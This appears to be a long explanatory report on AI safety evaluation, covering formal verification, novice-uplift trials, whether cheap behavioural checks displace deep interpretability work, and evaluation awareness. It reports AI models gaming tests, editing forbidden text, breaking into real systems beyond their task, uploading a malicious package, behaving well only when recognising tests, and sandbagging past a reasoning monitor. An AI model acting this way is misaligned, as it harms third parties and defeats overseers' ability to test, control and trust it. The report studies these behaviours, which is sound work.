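An incomplete specification can be worse than useless if an AI is trying to satisfy it. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by having it stop storing the data. The changed database passed every test, and a proof based on the same incomplete requirements would presumably have succeeded too.

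AI can also change text it should leave alone. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had language models repair broken proofs. The proof checker accepted 144 final results, but in six of them the models had altered text they had no permission to change. This never happened when a model could edit only the body of the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise recommends further tests of AI-written proofs for Lean, a widely used proof checker, before people rely on them.

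Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for a company that specialises in formal verification, so they have an interest in saying so, but the xv6 and Anthropic projects support their conclusion.

Labs have so far used cheaper proofs mostly on software. Anthropic moved quickly to verify other people's libraries, but it did not list formal proof among its methods for assessing Mythos 5.1's alignment in September. The drop in cost is recent, and labs may find more uses for proof. Cost seems to have been the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software, while the main obstacle for language models seems to be the lack of a specification to check them against, which cheaper proofs don't solve. Interpretability doesn't face the same obstacle, since researchers can learn something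 about a model without first defining everything it should do.

### Testing whether a model helps novices

For trials with people, the question is easier to state than to answer. Researchers might ask whether access to a model makes a novice more likely to complete a dangerous laboratory task. In a randomised trial, they assign participants by chance to work with or without the model, so that any difference in skill or motivation between the groups is down to luck. They then compare the results:

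risk ratio = share who succeed with the model / share who succeed without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the success rate. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the trial hasn't shown an effect, but it may still have ruled out a large one.

In the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people, Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. To complete the cell-culture task, they had to transfer human cells to fresh containers three times in a row and keep more than 85% of them alive. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

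Hong and colleagues compared the groups' success rates on the core sequence of steps and on four separate tasks. All five comparisons were inconclusive about whether AI helped. Cell culture came closest to a clear result, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. That result is less reliable because people may have dropped out for reasons related to their group.

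A much larger trial would have been needed to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group would need about 320 people, making the trial four times as large. Participants would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed $25 an hour, their time would cost $2.5 million, compared with $600,000 for the trial that took place. Neither figure includes staff, equipment or materials. This helps explain why safety researchers name time and funding as the main barriers to human studies.

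The trial's interval ended at 2.6, which was good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed. But the trial could not show whether the models gave novices a smaller advantage.

More detailed measurements showed that the AI group did better at 21 of 22 monitored steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Asking participants whether AI helped would have been a poor substitute for these measurements, because during the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

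AI can't shorten a trial like this as easily as it shortens a proof, because cells need time to grow and novices need time to make mistakes. The trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic would face the same delay if it ran its influence-campaign test with real people.

Researchers can save time and money by keeping participants at computers, but learn less about participants' practical skills, such as keeping equipment sterile. Spreading people over many tasks also reduces the data for each task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used eight sets of tasks, and the 47 people in its coding group typically completed only one task each.

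## Whether cheap checks displace deep work

Even without cheap checks, AI labs might run few long trials and prove little about their models, because trials take months and nobody knows how to specify honesty for a proof. So if a lab runs many cheap checks and does little deep work, the first didn't necessarily cause the second. Cheap checks displace deep work only if a lab does less deep work than it would have done with fewer cheap checks and the same budget and deadlines.

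Safety checks can displace deep work even while deep work is growing. Suppose a lab builds a new automated audit, and its interpretability team grows from 10 people to 15. The audit displaced five people's work if the team would otherwise have grown to 20, but none if it would have grown to 15 anyway.

### Telling displacement from its alternatives

Cheap checks may add to deep work rather than displace it, if they mostly use computing time that the lab would not have given to slower research. They may also pick out the cases that need deep work, as a blood test picks out the patients who need a scan. Or a common cause, such as competition, may affect how much of each a lab does. A lab that launches a model every few weeks will run more cheap checks and fewer deep studies, and cancelling the checks would not bring the studies back.

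These accounts predict different responses to two changes a lab could make:

| Account | More cheap checks, same budget and deadlines | More time before launch, same cheap checks |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Deep work falls | Deep work may rise |
| Addition | No change | Little change |
| Screening | Deep work rises if the checks flag more cases and falls if they clear more | Little change |
| Common cause (lack of time) | No change | Deep work rises |

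A lab could run this test on itself by introducing a new automated audit for some of its models before others and recording how many weeks staff spent on deep work in each case. No lab appears to have published such a comparison, so the argument for displacement has to rely on economic theory, studies of other fields and a few episodes at the labs.

### How rewarding one task can reduce another

The standard theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers.

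A simplified version of the theory needs only a little algebra. An employee puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure and t₂ into one it can't. The employer pays a bonus of α for each unit of t₁. Let m be the employee's own interest in the work, and let k, a number between −1 and 1, describe how the tasks interact. If k is positive, work on one task makes the other more tiring. If k is negative, work on one makes the other easier. The employee's personal cost is

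cost = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂ − m(t₁ + t₂)

The employee chooses the amounts of effort that make αt₁ − cost as large as possible, which gives

t₂ = m/(1 + k) − αk/(1 − k²)

The first term is the effort the unmeasured task would get without a bonus, and the second is the effect of the bonus. Suppose the employee starts with 4 units of effort on each task, and the employer then offers a bonus of 3. Measured effort doubles to 8 whether k is 0.5 or −0.5, but unmeasured effort falls to 2 if k is 0.5 and rises to 6 if k is −0.5.

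The theory therefore predicts that one task will displace the other only when the two compete. Auditing a model and studying its internals compete when the same researcher has to do both in the same week. But an audit can also help the study by turning up puzzling transcripts that the researcher would have needed weeks to find.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine an extreme case, in which the employee cares only about total effort and will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. If the employer then offers any bonus for the measured task, however small, the employee puts all their effort into that task and none into the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus. Companies sometimes do this. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while people who ran nearly identical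 restaurants as franchises kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. The theory's explanation is that a manager paid for short-term sales might neglect the value of the business itself, which is hard to measure. This comparison wasn't an experiment, so other explanations are possible.

Another remedy is to put the tasks in separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first. AI labs have done something like this. According to Axios, every frontier lab now has a team whose mission is to understand what its own AI is doing. A researcher on such a team has little reason to drop a study of a model's internals to improve an audit score that someone else is responsible for.

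Separate jobs don't protect the team's budget, though, because executives still decide how many people and chips each team gets, and outsiders reward some results more than others. The 2024 analysis of company incentives found that evaluations support a lab's claims of safety, while interpretability mostly helps the lab hire. If displacement happens at labs, it is therefore more likely to happen when executives set team budgets than when researchers plan their week.

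### Urgent work and early failure

Effort can shift even without a bonus. Herbert Simon, quoted in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*, wrote that large organisations suffer from "a kind of Gresham's Law". Gresham's law holds that bad money drives out good, and in Simon's version everyday pressures and crises drive out planning. Managers never have enough time and attention for everything that might matter.

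A web page by Abramowitz credits the idea to Simon and James March, whose 1958 book *Organizations* was commemorated in a 2019 review, *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*. The page describes how people try to clear small matters off their desks before turning to serious decisions, and never finish clearing them. A safety team with a launch every few weeks could easily work this way, since there is always another model to test. But this is a general observation about organisations, with no measurement of how much planning they lose.

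New methods have a further handicap, because they tend to look bad at first. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, studied a worker who chooses between a familiar method and a new one over two rounds. The familiar method succeeds with probability p. The new one starts with a lower expected probability, q, but if it succeeds once, the worker raises that estimate to s, which is higher than p. If it fails, the worker goes back to the familiar method. Trying the new method is worthwhile when

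q ≥ p / (1 + s − p)

If p is 0.6 and s is 0.8, the new method is worth trying over two rounds when q is at least 0.5. Over ten rounds, the worker can use what they learned from the first attempt nine more times, so the difference s − p counts nine times and the minimum q falls to about 0.21. A long horizon therefore makes much riskier experiments worthwhile, but a researcher whose manager reviews the results at every launch doesn't have one, even if the lab does.

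Manso concludes that an employer who wants exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay for later success. Someone who starts badly and ends well should earn more than someone who does the reverse. Job security and prompt feedback also help. Unlike the theory of measured tasks, Manso's applies even if the employer can measure everything perfectly.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested it by having people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Participants chose the location, recipe, colour and price, and started with a letter from the previous manager describing a decent strategy for the business district. The best strategy was to move to the school and change nearly everything else. The three main groups, of 46 to 51 people each, differed only in how the experimenters paid them:

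| Pay | Finished in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |

People with a share of all the profits tended to adjust the old recipe. They tried another location in about half of the first ten rounds, compared with 80% for those whose early profits didn't count. People on a fixed wage explored a lot but less systematically, and only 55% kept careful notes, compared with 82% of the most successful group. The experimenters offered another group the same pay for late success but threatened to end the game early if the first ten rounds went badly. Only 45% of that group ended up in the best location. Promising a payment if the game ended early raised this to 65%.

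The experiment is good evidence that judging people on early results can reduce exploration. But the game was designed to include a better location, and nothing guarantees that AI safety has a better option to find. If deep methods aren't better than behavioural tests, a lab that keeps improving its tests is making the right choice. The participants also had only their own profits to consider, while interpretability researchers often enjoy the slow work and may do it without encouragement.

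### Cancer trials that finish sooner

Drug companies face a choice more like the labs' choice between quick and slow studies. They usually have to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes years if the patients were likely to survive for years anyway. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A private company funded the trial for an advanced stage, which took 3 years, while the US National Cancer Institute funded the trial for an early stage, which took 18.

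They matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. The number of trials fell steeply as survival improved:

| Type of patient or aim | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Generally poor | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer still in one place | About 70% | 6,083 |
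| Preventing cancer | Not applicable | 523 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, each ten-percentage-point increase in the survival rate was associated with about 8.7% fewer trials. By itself, this pattern has more than one possible explanation, as does the labs' preference for cheap checks. Companies might avoid early-stage cancer because trials take too long, or because scientists have fewer promising ideas for treating it.

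Data on blood cancers helped to separate the two explanations. For leukaemia and lymphoma, regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign, such as blood-cell counts, that predicts survival. A trial can then finish quickly even if patients live for years. The number of trials for these cancers did not fall as survival rose, as it should have if a lack of ideas or demand explained the pattern. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers. The difference disappeared for the deadliest cancers, where an ordinary trial is short anyway.

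Data on patient survival fit this account. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both more and less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers it improved mostly among the deadliest.

Governments also want quick results, so Budish and colleagues compared private and public funding. Trials became less common as survival rose in both groups, but the drop was steeper for private funders. After they excluded six trials with apparent date errors, essentially all the trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder were publicly funded. They estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays.

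Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* argues that the registry behind the trial data is a non-random subset of a larger one and gives a biased picture of cancer trials. The funder was also unknown for about half the trials. But the number of approved drugs, which came from a separate list, also fell as survival rose, so flaws in the registry are unlikely to explain the whole result.

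This is strong evidence that delay reduces research, which supports the claim that labs choose quick methods partly because they are quick. It is much weaker evidence that quick methods displace slow ones, because a company that avoided an 18-year trial may have spent the money on a 3-year trial, on dividends or on something else. The results on surrogate endpoints even suggest the opposite of displacement, since a quicker measurement led to more research on patients with long survival.

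AI labs differ from drug companies in ways that matter for both conclusions. A patent usually runs from the date of discovery, so a long trial uses up years in which a company could sell the drug without competition. Budish and colleagues can't separate the effect of patents from that of impatience. A safety study doesn't use up a patent, although a new model can make its results out of date. A drug company also can't sell a drug until the trial succeeds, whereas a lab can usually sell a model without a deep study, so the lab has even less incentive to wait. Doctors have good evidence that blood counts predict survival in leukaemia, but nobody has comparable evidence that a good audit score predicts how a much more capable model will behave.

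### Searching under the streetlight

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) tests whether good information about one option can make people search less among the others. The title refers to an old joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The study tests displacement more directly than the cancer study does, because the researchers changed what people knew about one option and observed the effect on the others.

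In their experiment, 180 people played 720 rounds of a game in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60% of the time), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). Players chose a mountain in turn, saw what everyone had found, and chose again. Players who chose the same mountain each received the full value of its gem. In some rounds, the researchers revealed one gem at the start.

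In one set of values they used, a topaz was worth 1 point, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11, and an unknown mountain was worth 4 on average. Suppose the players know where a ruby is. A player who explores instead of taking it gives up 2 points on average in the first turn. The player has a 20% chance of finding a diamond, which would add 5 points in the second turn, so exploring gains back only 1 point on average. But everyone else could also go to the diamond, so the group of five would gain 5 points on average in the second turn, more than the 2 lost in the first. The group therefore does better if someone explores, even though that player would do better by taking the ruby.

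People behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. When the researchers revealed a ruby, a mediocre result, the share of unknown mountains that groups explored was 38.6 percentage points lower than when nothing was revealed. Groups were also 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one, and their total payoff was about 5% lower. Revealing a topaz, a bad result, had no significant effect.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Among 3,864 diseases, those for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough later than those for which they had found only weak candidates. A moderately promising discovery delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. For example, a 1982 study linked Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, to a gene called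 APOA1. Scientists followed that lead and didn't find the gene that actually causes the disease until 1999.

Diseases with promising early leads could differ from other diseases in ways that also affect later discoveries. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the fact that scientists tend to study a gene earlier if mice have it too, because the work is cheaper. It is partly luck whether those shared genes are promising for a particular disease. The researchers reached the same conclusion with this method.

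A behavioural audit might be like the ruby in the game, since it is reliable and useful but may be much less informative than a better method. But players had to give up the ruby for a turn to explore, whereas a lab can run the audit and study the model's internals at the same time. The effect should therefore be smaller at labs, unless the audit and the study of internals compete for the same people.

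The temptation to let others explore applies better to labs. If one lab learns how to detect hidden goals and publishes the method, every lab can use it. In the game, the effect shrank when players had to compete for the gems. When only three players could earn a payoff from a mountain, revealing a ruby reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points, and when only one could, it had no significant effect. Labs compete fiercely to sell models, but this doesn't make them compete over published safety methods. A lab might explore more if it could keep the benefits to itself, but the public would then lose much of them.

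The streetlight effect can also occur within deep methods. Sparse autoencoders produced attractive early results, and results like these could keep interpretability researchers from looking for a better technique. Whether this would be a mistake depends on how common breakthroughs are. Hoelzemann and colleagues show that if they are rare enough, even the group does best to stay with the option it knows. People who doubt that interpretability will ever succeed are in effect saying that its breakthroughs are that rare.

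### Evidence that persuades decision-makers

A lab might prefer behavioural tests even if deep methods cost the same. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that findings from a model's internals alone probably won't convince enough people to take strong, expensive action, such as withdrawing the model. Suppose a tool that reads a model's internal knowledge reports that one of the model's actions will have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. According to the essay, people who still can't see how the action would cause harm after an explanation probably won't act on the report, even if the tool has excellent theoretical and experimental support.

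The imaginary lab's release decision depends on the likelihood ratio that executives believe. A bad result from the deep study was strong enough to stop the release, but executives who distrust the method may treat it as weak evidence and release the model anyway. The study is then worthless to the decision, and neither cutting its cost nor running fewer behavioural tests would help. The executives' distrust is therefore a common cause, not an example of displacement.

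An episode at OpenAI fits the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a benchmark broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios reports that the company then slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security. Anyone can understand why a break-in is bad. After the break-in, investigators also read one agent's written reasoning, which helped explain the behaviour. The agent had acknowledged that the attack was outside its task's intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

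Anthropic's white-box findings on Mythos 5.1, by contrast, did not delay its launch, although some of them suggested that the model knew it was making things up. Those findings were also much less serious than a break-in, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two types of evidence. The essay argues about how people would react but doesn't report any study of executives who received each kind of evidence.

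Redwood Research still sees several uses for work on a model's internals. Such work could help researchers find an input that makes the model do something plainly bad, which they could then show to others, or help people interpret an action they have already seen. Staff who trust the method could take more precautions, as long as these weren't too burdensome. Evidence from a model's internals might also persuade more people if it had a record of predicting what models do. One reader saw the essay as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their results better.

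Deep work complements behavioural testing in these uses, but the uses favour some kinds of deep work over others. A method that leads to an incriminating transcript can easily influence the decision, while one that shows only a suspicious internal pattern is unlikely to do so unless executives already trust it.

### What frameworks and laws ask for

Another way to make internal evidence affect a lab's decisions is to agree beforehand how the lab will respond to it. Redwood Research suggests that a finding could trigger a commitment the lab had already made, or even a binding contract. The obvious place for such a commitment is the lab's safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

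Most frontier safety frameworks commit companies to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A company could satisfy such wording with cheap checks alone, but the wording doesn't prevent deep work.

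Two sets of rules give the frameworks some legal force. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In both cases, as Stelling and colleagues describe them, the company writes its own framework, so a cautious company has a reason to promise only tests it is sure it can finish. A promise to explain a model's behaviour before launch would be risky if four attempts in five ended without an answer. This would give companies an incentive to prefer cheap checks, though its strength is unclear, partly because nobody yet knows what would count as a violation in California.

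Stricter frameworks could strengthen the incentive. Stelling and colleagues want companies to set measurable thresholds in advance and state which safeguards they will require if a model crosses one. This would make it easier to hold companies to their commitments, but by Holmstrom and Milgrom's logic, it could also draw effort towards whatever the thresholds measure. The proposal reduces this danger by allowing qualitative conditions and by asking for positive evidence of safety when other protections aren't enough. A deep method might supply that evidence.

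Companies may also lack the methods to do better. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while analysing the risks of advanced AI may require practices that are still being developed.

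Even a demanding threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the deep work. Anthropic's influence-campaign test could show that a model was below the upper tier for harmful manipulation, but not that it had reached that tier. When Mythos 5.1 scored too high for the test to rule out the upper tier, Anthropic launched it without waiting for a better test.

### When a quick test leads to deeper work

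Every frontier lab has an interpretability team, which is some evidence against displacement. Labs already had behavioural tests that nearly always return a score, and they still pay people to do research that often doesn't produce one. But these teams may be smaller than they would be without the tests. To judge that, we'd need several years of figures on each team's staff and chips, which labs rarely publish.

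Individual cases are more informative about how the two kinds of work interact. Anthropic used its activation-reading tool on an early version of Opus 4.6 that was answering English questions in Russian, and on Mythos 5.1 transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged. In both cases, observing the model's behaviour identified what the deeper work then studied. These cases fit screening and correspond to a negative k in the algebra, where more effort on one task makes the other easier.

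A quick check can also end an investigation, as it did in Google DeepMind's study of Gemini and shutdown. If the check's answer was wrong or incomplete, the check displaced work worth doing.

Published cases probably make screening look more common than it is, because a lab is more likely to describe strange behaviours its researchers explained than ones nobody had time to pursue. Much better evidence would be the number of flagged cases that receive no deeper study, and the reasons why. The lab would be short of time if staff usually had to move on to testing the next model, whereas the audit would be displacing deeper work if staff considered a good audit score sufficient.

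### How much of the premise survives

Little direct evidence supports the claim that cheap checks have reduced the total amount of deep work at AI labs. The clearest case of a lab turning away from a deep method is Google DeepMind, which changed its strategy after disappointing results. The cancer trials show that delay discourages research, but not that quick studies take resources from slow ones. The lemonade-stand and gem experiments show that rewards and information can reduce exploration, but only in games designed so that exploring could be worthwhile.

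A narrower claim is more plausible. When a quick test satisfies the person making a release decision, nobody may do the slower study of the same question, even if there was time for it. This is most likely with release decisions because someone has to approve the model by a certain date and needs evidence that others will accept. It is less likely in research teams, whose members have separate jobs and often want to do the slow work anyway.

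Even there, skipping the slower study affects safety only when the quick test's result was wrong and the study could have corrected it.

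## What cheap checks miss and whether deep methods would catch it

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model behaved perfectly in tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving. When researchers altered its activations to make it less likely to recognise a test, it sometimes misbehaved. This is the best-documented case of white-box work finding something that a quick behavioural test had missed. But in 2026 Claude models broke into real computer systems, and Anthropic learned most of what it knows about those break-ins by studying what the models wrote and did.

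### A perfect score from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test of 100 honeypots, simulated situations where a model could gain from doing something wrong and seems unlikely to get caught. In one, the model plays a company's assistant that has been leaking techniques to students. It learns that a scan will soon expose the leak and that it could delete the evidence while logging is off. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the 100 honeypots, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the situation looked like a test.

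Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes such a score hard to interpret. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass about as often as an honest model, making the likelihood ratio close to 1. When Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5, it could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

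Anthropic's researchers could already see that the model rarely misbehaved when it mentioned a test. They also wanted to know whether suspicions it didn't mention affected its behaviour, so they needed to change the suspicion without changing the scenario. To do this they used steering vectors, directions in a model's activations that researchers add or subtract while the model runs. The simplest kind comes from a pair of sentences:

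v = h("The following is a fictional scenario.") − h("The following is a real scenario.")

h′ = h − c·v

Here h(…) is the activation at the last token of a sentence. Much of what the two sentences have in common cancels out, which leaves v as a rough direction for "fictional rather than real". The researchers subtracted c times v from h at every token, pushing the model towards treating the scenario as real. They chose c by trial and error, because a small change had no effect and a large one produced gibberish. They excluded garbled transcripts.

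They tried 14 vectors in all. Four came from pairs of sentences, and ten from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Anthropic reports these results on the honeypots:

| Model and change | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random SAE features suppressed | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, test-related vectors suppressed | 0% to 8–9%, mostly 5% or less |
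| Sonnet 4, unchanged | about 11% |

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so as the main control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the test-related ones. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often, but it never misbehaved. This control is less exact for the sentence-pair vectors, because their sizes varied. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, so luck may have raised it a little.

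The effect varied by test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few per cent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and on the honeypots it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the final model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that it had also improved in other ways. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness was not the main explanation, because the model also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from real use.

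The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. Recognising a test may remind a model of its principles, and the vectors may have suppressed some of those principles along with the suspicion. When researchers suppressed one sentence-pair vector, the model deleted the incriminating files without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the suppression may have impaired the model's reasoning. Researchers can check a suppression method by trying it on a model they have trained to behave differently in tests, because they know what the method should reveal. Hua has worked on such models.

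### Why a simple method was enough

Researchers can make a sentence-pair vector from two short prompts and a subtraction, without training an SAE or tracing a circuit. Yet in the file-deletion scenario, such a vector turned a refusal into misconduct. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 50 of the automated audit's scenarios, one SAE feature and one sentence-pair vector each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The model went along with harmful instructions more often, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

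The simple method worked because the question was narrow. The researchers wanted to know whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, and they could learn this without knowing how the model recognised one. Anthropic says it does not yet understand the underlying mechanism.

Another of its methods didn't alter activations at all. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model's scores and an older model's:

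amplified logits = new + α(new − old)

With α set to 1, the amplified model sometimes called a scenario a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not. This suggests Sonnet 4.5 had some inclination to suspect a test even when it didn't mention one.

Both methods are quick and repeatable, and Anthropic has since run suppression experiments on another model. So they are closer to cheap checks than to deep methods, even though they test for causation. The case is good evidence for giving testers access to a model's internals. It is weaker evidence that labs lose information by not funding projects that take years, though the SAE features did come from such research.

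### Awareness in later models

A lab can decide not to rely on a test that its model recognises. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, murder someone or frame someone for a financial crime, because the model so often recognised them as tests. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

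The table shows how often several models wrote that they might be in a test. The figures for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Test | Mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Apollo's deception tests (awareness of alignment testing only) | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Financial crimes | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Honeypots | over 80% |
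| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Research sabotage | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replays of real coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replays of real coding tasks | 9.6% |

Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 10% to 100%, so no single figure describes how aware a model is. Comparing models on the same test is more useful, and in those comparisons Astra noticed tests more often than earlier OpenAI models. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and the model's awareness was high, so Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

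Even if a model often recognises that it is being tested, that awareness may not be why it behaves better. Across Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5, the model deceived less in simulated environments where it more often recognised an alignment test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* attributes this pattern to differences between the environments, since awareness and deception had no consistent link within a single environment. Apollo therefore stopped treating the pattern as clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5 more honest. Suppressing awareness inside the model avoids this problem because the scenario stays the same.

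Labs can also make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending. Another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This behavioural method addresses much of the problem that Anthropic used steering to study, though it can't rule out that a model suspected a test without writing so.

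### Failing on purpose

A model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Nobody can distinguish this from a real lack of ability by looking at the score alone. The model's written reasoning may reveal the sandbagging, so labs use other models to monitor that reasoning.

OpenAI tested a monitor that reads the model's reasoning by instructing Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The monitor caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

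The experiment measured what Astra could do under instruction, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. But the experiment identifies information that behavioural checks could lose. OpenAI says the results make it more important to develop audits that don't depend on a model's written reasoning, and it is investigating monitors that read activations. It is not yet clear whether such monitors would catch a model that was trying to fail.

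### The incidents that Anthropic's audits missed

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found the first three by reviewing its own transcripts. It found the fourth in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by outside evaluators at AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the missing precaution was not better isolation.

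Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned it that its models were capable of such serious misconduct. It initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and by taking reckless risks to finish the task. It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

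Most of the evidence for this conclusion came from behavioural experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action from the incident, out of context, and the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the model partway through the transcript with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not significantly change what it did. A reminder of which systems the exercise covered stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

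Anthropic also used its natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. A second white-box tool found slightly more signs of uncertainty than the model had expressed. Anthropic considered these results inconclusive on their own, but weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. It trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The white-box tools were most relevant to whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems, but their results didn't settle that question.

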